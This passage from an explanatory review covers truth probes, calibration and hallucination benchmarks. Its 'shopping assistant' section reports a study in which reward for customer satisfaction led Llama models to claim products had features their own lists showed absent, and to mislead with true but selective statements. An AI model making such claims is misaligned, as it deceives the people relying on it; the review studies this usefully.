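Memorisation and separation overlapped much more in Pythia than in the small models, perhaps because Pythia kept encountering new facts. The researchers found no evidence that normalisation produces the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. They present their small model as one way a truth signal can arise, and expect that large models may use others.

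They then tested whether false statements in a prompt make Llama 3 8B more likely to complete later sentences falsely. The model completed sentences about which language a person speaks, after other sentences of the same type. The right answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after true ones. When they shifted the model's activations from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones, the right answer tended to become more probable, even after false sentences.

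The hypothesis predicts this result, but a list that pairs people with the wrong languages also has an obvious pattern, and a good text predictor might continue it even if falsehoods had not clustered in its training data. To show that clustering caused the effect, researchers would have to examine the training text or change it.

### Whether falsehoods cluster in ordinary text

Ravfogel and colleagues offer evidence about ordinary text, using a collection of texts labeled for how certain it was that each event had happened. Of about 71,000 events with a definite label, 2.1% were labeled "certain-false". If these events were scattered at random, both events in a pair from the same document would have this label about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that false assertions tend to cluster in the same article.

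The labels do not support this conclusion. The collection comes from *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which uses the label for events that a text presents as certainly not having happened. In one example, a driver applied the brakes but "was unable to stop in time". The label applies to "stop", because the driver did not stop, but the sentence itself may be true. GPT-3.5 had already labelled some of the events as having happened. Human annotators judged the rest from the text alone, so they had no way to identify a false claim.

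Some false claims would not have received this label anyway, because the annotation rules generally treat an event as merely possible if the text attributes it to someone's subjective account, and Ravfogel and colleagues discarded all events labelled possible. They also describe the documents as news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *MAVEN*, took them from Wikipedia. An accurate encyclopedia article about a failed rescue will mention several things that did not happen. The figures show that such events cluster, but they don't show that false statements do.

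The hypothesis may still be correct. A website that promotes one conspiracy theory probably promotes others, and a good reference work probably contains few errors of any kind. Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by checking the facts in a large sample of web pages and comparing the number of pages containing several false statements with the number expected by chance.

Even if falsehoods do cluster, the theory explains how a model could distinguish statements that agree with what it has memorised from statements that do not, rather than true statements from false ones. In the simplified world, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject. False texts contain random errors, so no single false attribute becomes common. If most of the texts said that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the same mechanism would treat Sydney as true and Canberra as false.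 If half of the texts followed one coherent false system, as in some of Krestnikov's experiments, a model might separate the two systems, but nothing in the data would indicate which was true.

### Reading truth from activations

To train a probe for truth, researchers usually take many statements they know to be true or false and record a model's activations at the last token of each. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Its weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe classifies a statement by how far its activations lie along that direction.

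Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network as their probe. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics. About half were false, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic. The table gives its accuracy for two open models from Meta, using the layer that worked best on average.

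| Topic left out of training | OPT-6.7B | Llama 2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | 81% | 92% |
| Inventions | 73% | 89% |
| Chemical elements | 62% | 69% |
| Animals | 61% | 78% |
| Companies | 81% | 87% |
| Scientific facts | 68% | 83% |
| Average | 71% | 83% |

With other layers, the averages fell as low as 64% and 71%. Even these were better than asking OPT-6.7B whether each statement was true, which was about 54% accurate when the prompt included a few examples. A probe trained on sentence representations from BERT, an older language model, also scored about 54%. The activations of OPT-6.7B therefore contained information missing from its answers, and the probe could not have got this information from the wording alone.

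The probe was less accurate on text that the model wrote itself, which matters more for hallucination. OPT-6.7B generated 245 sentences that made factual claims, and 48.6% of them were true. The probe's accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, and it classified about 70% of the sentences as true. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that it may have accepted anything plausible. Raising the threshold for "true" increased the best accuracy to 71%.

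They also explain that a model might write something its own activations then mark as false because it commits to each word before choosing the rest of the sentence. When they asked GPT-4 to continue "Pluto is the smallest", it wrote that Pluto was the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, although Pluto is one of the largest. The opening left the model few ways to finish the sentence truthfully. A truth signal that becomes clear only at the end of a sentence comes too late to prevent this kind of error.

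*LUMOS* (2026) adapts the same probe to multiple-choice questions, giving each of the four answers a truth score and selecting the highest. This avoids having to choose a threshold. However, an answer can score higher than the other three even if the model's activations don't mark it as true.

### Finding the distinction without labels

A probe trained on labelled examples learns whatever separates the statements researchers marked true from those they marked false, including the researchers' mistakes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that needs no labels. The model is given a question, such as whether cats are mammals, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No". Exactly one answer is correct, so the probabilities that each is true should add up to 1.

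The method trains a probe on many such pairs by minimising this quantity, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two versions:

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term penalises inconsistency, and the second penalises a probe that gives both versions a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total penalty of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. Before training the probe, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last.

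The unsupervised method was tested on six models and ten datasets. Averaged over five of the models, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for their bias towards particular answers. The average excludes the sixth model because it had been trained on most of the datasets. A probe trained with labels scored 83.7%, so the unsupervised method missed much of the information in the activations.

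In another test, the researchers put several wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This barely affected most of the models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA's activations was 82.1% with the ordinary prompts and 83.8% with the misleading ones. The activations still differed between right and wrong answers when the model's output had become less reliable, which is evidence that a model can represent this difference without fully using it.

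Another weakness of the method is that its formula lets a probe score well by detecting any property that one version has and the other lacks. If every question mentioned a politician's opinion, for example, the probe could learn to detect whether an answer agreed with the politician. The formula also does not identify which group of answers is true. Burns and colleagues tried both possibilities and reported the higher accuracy, although they describe a way to decide without labels, using statements joined with "and". Several of their datasets were about something other than facts, such as whether a film review was positive.

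### One direction for different subjects

If a model represents truth in a general way, a probe trained on one subject should work on a very different one. Marks and Tegmark tested this in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) with simple statements about city locations, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. True and false statements followed the same template, so the probes could not use differences in style.

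The researchers first identified which activations affected whether the model called a statement true. They asked Llama 2 13B to label the statement that Chicago is in Canada as TRUE or FALSE. They then replaced some of the activations with those from the same prompt about Toronto, one position and layer at a time, and measured how much each replacement moved the model towards TRUE. Replacing activations at the end of the statement, including at its full stop, had a large effect, so the model seems to store a summary of the statement there.

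Probes trained on these activations transferred well in the larger Llama 2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Probes trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, though the two sets have almost nothing in common except that each mixes true and false statements.

Transfer was worse in smaller models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true statements for sentences containing "larger" was opposite to the one for sentences containing "smaller", whereas in the 70-billion-parameter model the two directions agreed. Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models represent superficial properties of a sentence, and that larger models come to represent more abstract ones, such as truth.

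"The Geometry of Truth" also tested whether models use the directions that its probes found to separate true statements from false ones. The test shifted a model's activations for a false statement along the probe's direction and checked whether the model then labelled the statement TRUE. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labelled true ones. For Llama 2 13B, a direction found from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 on statements about what Spanish words mean. Shifting true statements the other way scored 0.97.

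These scores come from a simple probe, which takes the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. Logistic regression, a standard method, classified the Spanish words about as accurately, but the direction it found scored only 0.33 and 0.52. A probe can therefore classify statements accurately as true or false without finding the direction that most affects the model's output.

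### Plausibility, consensus and familiarity

Truth and plausibility usually go together, so a probe could be detecting only how likely a text is. Some of Azaria and Mitchell's examples count against this. OPT-6.7B gave "The Earth is flat" a much higher probability than "The world is round and rotates", but the probe rated the first sentence 3% likely to be true and the second 62%. The model assigned a low probability to longer sentences and sentences with unusual words, whether or not they were true.

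Negated statements provide a better test. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. For negated statements about Spanish words, the correlation between truth and probability was −0.89, compared with 0.95 for the same statements without the negation. Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to distinguish likely from unlikely text, and it did worse than chance on datasets of this kind. The probes trained on truth must therefore have detected something other than how likely the text was.

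Marks and Tegmark found that in Llama 2 13B, the direction for likely text scored 0.70 in the test that made the model label false statements TRUE, nearly as high as some truth directions. They think this may reflect the close match between truth and probability in the Spanish statements, but they leave the question open. A large effect on the model's labels is therefore not enough to show that a direction represents truth.

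An early objection to probes also concerned negation. According to Marks and Tegmark, Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023 that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on statements containing "not". A probe trained only on positive statements about cities could succeed by detecting that Paris and France are closely associated, but it would then label "Paris is not in France" as true. Marks and Tegmark found that training on both statements and their negations made probes more accurate on other negated statements, which suggests that the failures came at least partly from narrow training data and not from the lack of a general truth signal.

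That reply leaves some doubts about transfer. Ravfogel and colleagues cite Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler's *Truth is Universal* among studies that found a truth signal across many subjects. They also cite *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), by Orgad and colleagues, as evidence that the signal may partly reflect features of a particular dataset. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) applies several kinds of probe to statements and to altered versions of them, and argues that representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance. If that is right, rewording a statement could weaken the signal without changing the statement's meaning. Success on short sentences with a fixed template would then overestimate how well a probe works on ordinary answers.

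Consensus is harder to rule out than plausibility. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot separate truth from properties such as "commonly believed", because they used only simple, uncontroversial statements. The flat Earth example cannot separate them either, since most writers who discuss the idea say it is false. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, however, a probe mostly classified plausible implanted facts as true although they were false, so at least in that case the signal followed what the model had learned from text rather than what was true.

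A model could also have a signal for whether it has any information about a subject. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Ferrando and colleagues studied whether models recognise the entities they are asked about. Ravfogel and colleagues list the paper among studies that read a model's uncertainty from its hidden states. A signal that a subject is unfamiliar would not show whether a statement is true, but it would be enough to avoid inventing the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' theorem, because the model needs only to detect that it has never read about the person.

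### When a truth signal would be a belief

Beliefs can be false, so a signal that follows consensus could still be a belief. Many people believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia only because every book they have seen says so. A stronger objection to calling the signal a belief is that the model might represent what people say without accepting it. If a probe classifies the claim that breaking a mirror brings bad luck as true, the model may be treating the claim as a fact, or it may only be representing that people often repeat it.

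One way to tell these apart is to look at what else the model infers. If it treats the superstition as a fact, it should also predict a higher rate of accidents among people who break mirrors, even when nobody mentions the superstition. If it only represents a popular saying, it should predict an ordinary rate. Slocum and colleagues similarly used their questions about bakery equipment to test an implanted fact through its consequences.

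A belief should also be consistent. If the signal marks a statement as true, it should mark the statement's negation as false, along with any sentence that joins the statement to a falsehood with "and". Rewording the statement or attributing it to a less respectable source should not change the result. This last requirement matters especially for the persona hypothesis, because a signal that only tracked whether a passage came from a reliable kind of source would mark a true sentence on a conspiracy website as false. The templates in Marks and Tegmark's experiments remove differences in style, so their probes must have detected more than style.

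Finally, the model has to use the signal. Marks and Tegmark showed that changing the signal affects the model's answer when a prompt asks it to label a statement TRUE or FALSE, but a model might use the signal for that task and not use it when answering an ordinary question. Ravfogel and colleagues provide some evidence of broader use. Their intervention tended to make the correct language more probable when Llama 3 8B was completing a sentence without being asked to judge whether anything was true.

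A model's answers sometimes disagree with what a probe reads from its activations. These disagreements alone don't show that the model is lying, because lying requires a fairly definite belief that the statement is false. Many of them occur when the probe or the model's answer is uncertain, with a probability close to 50%. A small difference can then put the two on opposite sides of 50%, even if the model has no settled belief to conceal.

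## How post-training changes the link between confidence and assertion

A model could assign a high probability to one answer and still assert another. Testing for this requires comparing what the model asserts with what it considers likely. Researchers mostly measure the latter by the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers or the confidence it states when asked, and post-training can change both.

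### Pretrained models judging their own answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested pretrained Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probability the largest model gave to a letter was close to how often options with that probability were right. They also had models answer open questions, then showed them each answer and asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. They call the probability the model gives to "(A)" P(True).

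Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated, but with 20 examples it became reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the same question also helped on tasks with short answers. In one illustration, the attempts to name the third US president include Thomas Jefferson twice and three other men once each, so some of the improvement may come from identifying which answer is repeated.

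Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. For each trivia question they drew 30 answers and used the share of correct ones as the target. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher prediction than one it can't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. After training only on trivia, the largest model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions, 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on programming and 0.61 on completing stories. But its predictions were poorly calibrated outside trivia. Such a predictor might also learn which questions are hard for everyone, so the researchers compared two equally capable models with different pretraining data. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

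The letter chosen on a multiple-choice test is a single token, but a free answer can be worded in many ways. For *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They measured the model's confidence as the share of answers in the largest group, so 35 answers meaning Paris would give 70%. They ran more than 650 tests on base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, including the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly.

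Their explanation is that pretraining should remove miscalibration because it raises the loss, but the model needs some estimate of its answer to correct its confidence from the first token. It usually has no such estimate when it works through a maths problem in text before answering, and calibration failed in that case. On school maths problems, the most common answer from base models was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the sampled answers.

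### Before and after reinforcement learning

The best-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It plots the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options A to D against how often they were right, using part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The pretrained model's results are close to perfect calibration, while the post-trained model's are far from it. Post-training did not make GPT-4 less accurate, since the two versions did about equally well on multiple-choice exams and the post-trained one scored much higher on TruthfulQA. OpenAI published almost nothing about the training method, so readers cannot tell from the plots which part of it made calibration worse.

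Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the open model Mistral 7B: the base model, one trained further on example answers, and one that was then also trained on people's preferences between answers. Only the version with preference training was badly miscalibrated. This fits their explanation, because training on example answers still uses cross-entropy and preference training does not, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

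Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the expected calibration error of six pairs of base and post-trained models on MMLU in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They sorted the probabilities that a model gave to the answer options into ten bands, found the gap between average probability and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighting each band by the number of probabilities in it.

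| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 points | 16.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 points | 10.9 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 points | 24.2 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 points | 13.7 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 points | 42.1 points |
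| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 points | 24.5 points |

After post-training, every model was more accurate but less calibrated. Most of the calibration loss remained when the researchers gave the post-trained models the same plain prompt as the base models, so the chat format caused only a small part of it.

A poorly calibrated model can still have information about which answers are likely. Kadavath and colleagues found that their own models looked very miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. Raising the temperature spreads a model's probabilities more evenly without changing their order. If a model gives one option 97% and three others 1% each, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the 97% to about 68%. Since the same temperature worked for all three tests, training had mainly exaggerated the differences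 between options. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that changing the temperature cannot repair.

### Confidence in words

Most users see a model's answer, sometimes with a statement of how sure the model is, but not its token probabilities. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers leaves this stated confidence unsupervised. A right answer earns the full reward whether the model states 60% or 100% confidence.

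Early reasoning models were extremely overconfident on hard questions. Scale AI asked OpenAI's models to state their confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The December 2024 version of o1 was on average 93% confident and got 8% right. The later o3 was 55% confident and got 20% right.

Results from 2026 vary by model and task. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but every model was overconfident when forecasting scientific developments. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.103 and was underconfident, while Gemini 3.1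 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Newer models were not always better. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), where models answered questions as agents, GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

Post-training therefore does not always cause overconfidence. But these tests do not include the models' base versions, so they cannot show how much post-training changed the models.

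A model can also be badly overconfident and still give estimates that help predict which problems it will solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its probability of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only nine (10%). Estimating 50% every time would have given it a better Brier score. But it resolved 3 of the 8 conjectures to which it gave 80–89%, and only 2 of the 42 to which it gave 50–59%. The AUROC was 0.71, although this figure is rough because there were only nine successes.

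Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence in an answer also depends on whose turn of the conversation contains it, which is irrelevant to whether it is correct. They showed models a question with an answer, placed in either the model's turn or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Confidence was on average 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, depending on how they asked. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points. The researchers tested all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the answers they placed in the model's turn were wrong. Average confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315%, although only one could be right.

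Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a reason to be confident in it. That would be sensible if the model had chosen the answer, but here it had not, and moving an answer from one turn to another gives no evidence about whether it is correct. Presenting a model's answers as the user's reduced its overconfidence without retraining.

Measurements inside models suggest that the link is weak where a model puts its internal confidence into words. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), a linear probe can read a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy from a model's activations, but stated confidence follows a different direction, almost perpendicular to the first. Values along perpendicular directions can still rise and fall together, so better evidence of a weak link is that steering stated confidence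 to match the internal estimate greatly reduced calibration error. Steering would have helped little if stated confidence had already fully reflected the estimate. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) likewise concludes that the signal is already present after pretraining, and that training a model to state calibrated confidence mainly improves how it turns this signal into words.

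### A shopping assistant trained to please

Overstating confidence in an answer is different from asserting something that the available information contradicts. Researchers can test for the second only in cases where the true answer and the rewarded answer differ. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) created such cases in a simulated online shop.

A customer sees the prices of three products and asks which has a certain feature, such as an OLED screen on a television. The assistant also sees a list of each product's features. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, 3,600 in all, in which the list shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it doesn't, or leaves the feature out. Customers are happiest if the cheapest product has what they want, so an assistant trained to please them has an incentive to say that it does. Another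 language model classified the assistant's claims.

The researchers compared Llama 3 8B before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction.

| What the list showed | Claimed the feature was present, before training | Claimed the feature was present, after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

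After training, more than 80% of the assistant's responses received the highest satisfaction rating. Llama 2 7B changed in much the same way. Its unfounded claims rose from 22.3% to 79.1% when the feature was unspecified and from 18.8% to 70.9% when it was absent.

The assistant had the same product information in its prompt before and after training, so it had not lost access to the facts. Liang and colleagues also asked it about the feature in a separate multiple-choice question and used the probability of the answer's first token as a measure of its belief. They conclude that the assistant's commitment to reporting the truth had weakened more than its grasp of the truth.

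After training, the claims still depended partly on the facts. The three percentages fall from 98% to 68%, whereas they would be equal if the claims were independent of the facts. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), dropped from 0.575 to 0.269.

This is direct evidence for DeVilling's argument that rewards for pleasing people can separate assertion from evidence. Someone who sees the model as Frankfurt's bullshitter would also predict it. But the effect comes from a particular reward. Developers who also reward correct answers would discourage these claims, and GPT-4's improvement on TruthfulQA shows that post-training can make answers more truthful.

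### The Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues propose a general measure of how far a model's claims depend on its beliefs. For each statement, p is the probability that the model gives to its being true, and y is 1 if the model claims that it is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The Bullshit Index is

BI is 1 − |r|, where r = [(mean p where y = 1) − (mean p where y = 0)] / σ × √(q(1 − q)).

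Here σ is the standard deviation of p, q is the share of statements that the model claims are true, and r is the ordinary correlation between p and y. An index near 0 means that the model's claims follow its beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means that its claims hardly depend on its beliefs.

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Their standard deviation is about 0.354. If the model asserts the first two statements and denies the others, the mean probability is 0.85 for the asserted statements and 0.15 for the denied ones, so the correlation r is (0.7 / 0.354) × 0.5, or about 0.99.

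| Statements asserted | Mean p, asserted | Mean p, denied | r | Bullshit Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| All four | 0.50 | none | undefined | undefined |

A model that asserts only the statements it rates as unlikely is lying systematically. Its index is as low as an honest model's, which fits Frankfurt's view that liars are not indifferent to truth, and the sign of r distinguishes the lying model from the honest one. The index is undefined for a model that asserts everything, even though such a model ignores its beliefs entirely. The formula also doesn't account for hedging or for answers of "I don't know".

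The index can also rise because a model's threshold for asserting things has dropped, even if its claims still depend on its beliefs. The model that asserts three statements has an index of 0.35, although it follows its beliefs strictly, asserting whatever it considers more than, say, 15% likely. In the shop, the index rose by 0.285 after training (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Some of this rise could come from a lower threshold, since the trained model said yes somewhat more often when the feature was present and far more often when it was unspecified or absent. A customer would be misled either way, but a model with a low threshold still uses its information, and a stricter reward might fix the problem just by raising the threshold.

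Inferring beliefs from multiple-choice probabilities adds to the uncertainty, because post-training distorts these probabilities, as the MMLU comparisons show. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding that the first-token probabilities of post-trained models often do not match the answers the models write out. This problem affects the conclusion that the model's beliefs stayed mostly intact, but not the finding that its claims shifted. Both Llama models are also small and old by 2026 standards. Because the facts in question were in the prompt, the experiment provides little evidence about facts that a model learned in pretraining.

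The index also doesn't capture statements that are true but misleading, which Liang and colleagues call paltering. For example, an assistant selling a risky fund might mention only its strong past returns. Paltering became much more common after training, and its estimated harm to customers nearly doubled. These results are less certain than those about explicit claims because they depend on another model's labels, and human raters agreed only slightly on which responses fit them.

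### Wrong answers despite the relevant facts

A model can also give an answer that conflicts with facts it has learned, even when it isn't rewarded for doing so. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 descriptions, each fitting two similar scientists except for one fact that ruled out one of them. For example, a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity could fit Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. Models had to choose between the two names without searching the web. Separate questions tested whether each model could correctly say if that fact was true of each scientist.

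| Model and setting | Wrong choices | Wrong choices when both facts were known | Share of all errors made with both facts known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
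| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.2% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 6.3% | 53.0% |

In most settings, the model made more than half of its errors despite having answered both factual questions correctly. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Gemini also helped write the descriptions, so its low error rate is hard to compare with the others. When the prompt included the scientists' full profiles, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings.

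Hu and colleagues think that models err because a strong association from pretraining, such as the one between relativity and Einstein, outweighs the word "not". They found similar errors on 500 everyday questions, with rates from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. A typical question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there.

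The researchers prove that a model will choose a sufficiently common association, but they assume that the rest of the prompt does not change which of the two candidates it favours. The proof therefore describes what would happen if frequency determined the answer, but cannot show that it did. A simple preference for famous names does not explain the errors, which were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Hu and colleagues could not inspect the models' training data or internal workings, and they present their evidence as behavioural.

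In a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, a detector based on Azaria and Mitchell's probe separated right choices from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.66, and a method that measures disagreement between repeated answers scored 0.53. If larger models are similar, these errors differ from the shopping assistant's false claims. The shopping assistant had been told that the feature was missing and could often have said so, whereas a model that picks Einstein may have no clear internal signal that its choice is wrong. It has failed to apply a fact that it can state when asked, as people sometimes do.

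## Error rates on factual benchmarks

Researchers usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for grading the answers, to measure how often a model states falsehoods. The same model can have very different error rates on different benchmarks. GPT-5 models make errors in about 1% of their claims on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics, according to *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). On that paper's own benchmark, where a model has to cite a source for every factual claim, GPT-5 with reasoning has a hallucination rate of 65%. Its rate is 81% on the benchmark from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025).

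These figures are compatible. The web covers LongFact's topics thoroughly, whereas the other two benchmarks include much more obscure material. The error rates also have different denominators. For LongFact and most of HalluHard, the rate is the share of checked claims that were false or unsupported. For AA-Omniscience, it is the number of false answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

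### Two models and 100 questions

Suppose two models take the same test of 100 questions. Model A answers 55 correctly and 27 wrongly, and abstains on 18. Model B answers 40 correctly and 6 wrongly, and abstains on 54.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (right answers, of all questions) | 55% | 40% |
| Wrong answers, of all questions | 27% | 6% |
| Wrong answers, of questions attempted | 33% | 13% |
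| Wrong answers, of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 10% |
| Right answers minus wrong answers | 28 | 34 |

The 60% and 10% are hallucination rates as AA-Omniscience defines them. Model A failed to answer 45 questions correctly and gave a false answer to 27 of those, or 60%. People often describe this as a rate of guessing, although some of the false answers may be confident mistakes rather than guesses. Readers can also easily mistake it for the share of a model's answers that are false, which is 33% for Model A.

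The choice of questions affects these measures differently. If the testers add 100 easy questions that both models answer correctly, the error rates halve to 13.5% and 3%, but the rates of guessing stay at 60% and 10%. The rate of guessing can also mislead. A model that got 98 questions right and two wrong would have a rate of 100%, while one that abstained on 99 and got the last one wrong would have a rate of 1%. In June 2026, the lowest rate on AA-Omniscience was 1%, which Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, recorded for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

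Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero, and a wrong answer loses p points, Model A scores 55 − 27p and Model B scores 40 − 6p. Model B scores higher when p is above about 0.71. Scoring by accuracy alone is the same as setting p to zero, which rewards guessing.

### TruthfulQA and larger models

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is an early benchmark of 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, for example whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues wanted to elicit imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text, as with Sydney in the second Australian collection.

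For a human baseline, one person answered 250 of the questions, with internet access and a suggested two minutes per question. This person's answers were true 94% of the time. The best model, the largest version of GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging truthful answers, reached 58%. An answer counted as true if it stated nothing false, so "No comment" qualified. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

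Surprisingly, larger models generally did worse. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 models what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered only that you smash a mirror.

Lin and colleagues argue that larger models do worse because they are better at predicting their training text, including its misconceptions. But the way they selected questions may have contributed. They tested questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used this experience to write the other 380. This would tend to make the largest GPT-3 look worse than smaller models. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-Neo/J, which had different training text, showed the same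 pattern. Larger models also did better on control questions that had the same syntax but did not involve misconceptions.

The scoring helped small models too, since uninformative answers are seldom false. Larger models still did worse on a multiple-choice version, which didn't allow vague answers, but no model did significantly better than chance on that version.

The 2021 finding that larger models were less truthful on TruthfulQA has not held as a general rule. It concerned models trained to imitate text, and Lin and colleagues expected fine-tuning on other objectives to help more than additional size. Later models such as InstructGPT and WebGPT did better on TruthfulQA, though still far below the human baseline, and post-training also raised GPT-4's score. On HalluHard, the hallucination rate falls as models get larger, from 85% for GPT-5-nano to 76% for GPT-5-mini and 72% for GPT-5.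 This is compatible with the 2021 result because HalluHard contains many obscure facts, which a larger model is more likely to have learned, while learning more from the training text can be a disadvantage on TruthfulQA's questions about popular errors. Those questions have also been public for years, so newer models may have trained on the answers.

### HalluHard and web search

OpenAI's SimpleQA results for two of its models differ even more in the rate of guessing. Of the questions each model did not get right, the older o4-mini gave a false answer to 99%, and gpt-5-thinking-mini to 33%. With web search, models can score close to the benchmark's ceiling. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and search, and about 3% of the benchmark is estimated to be in error.

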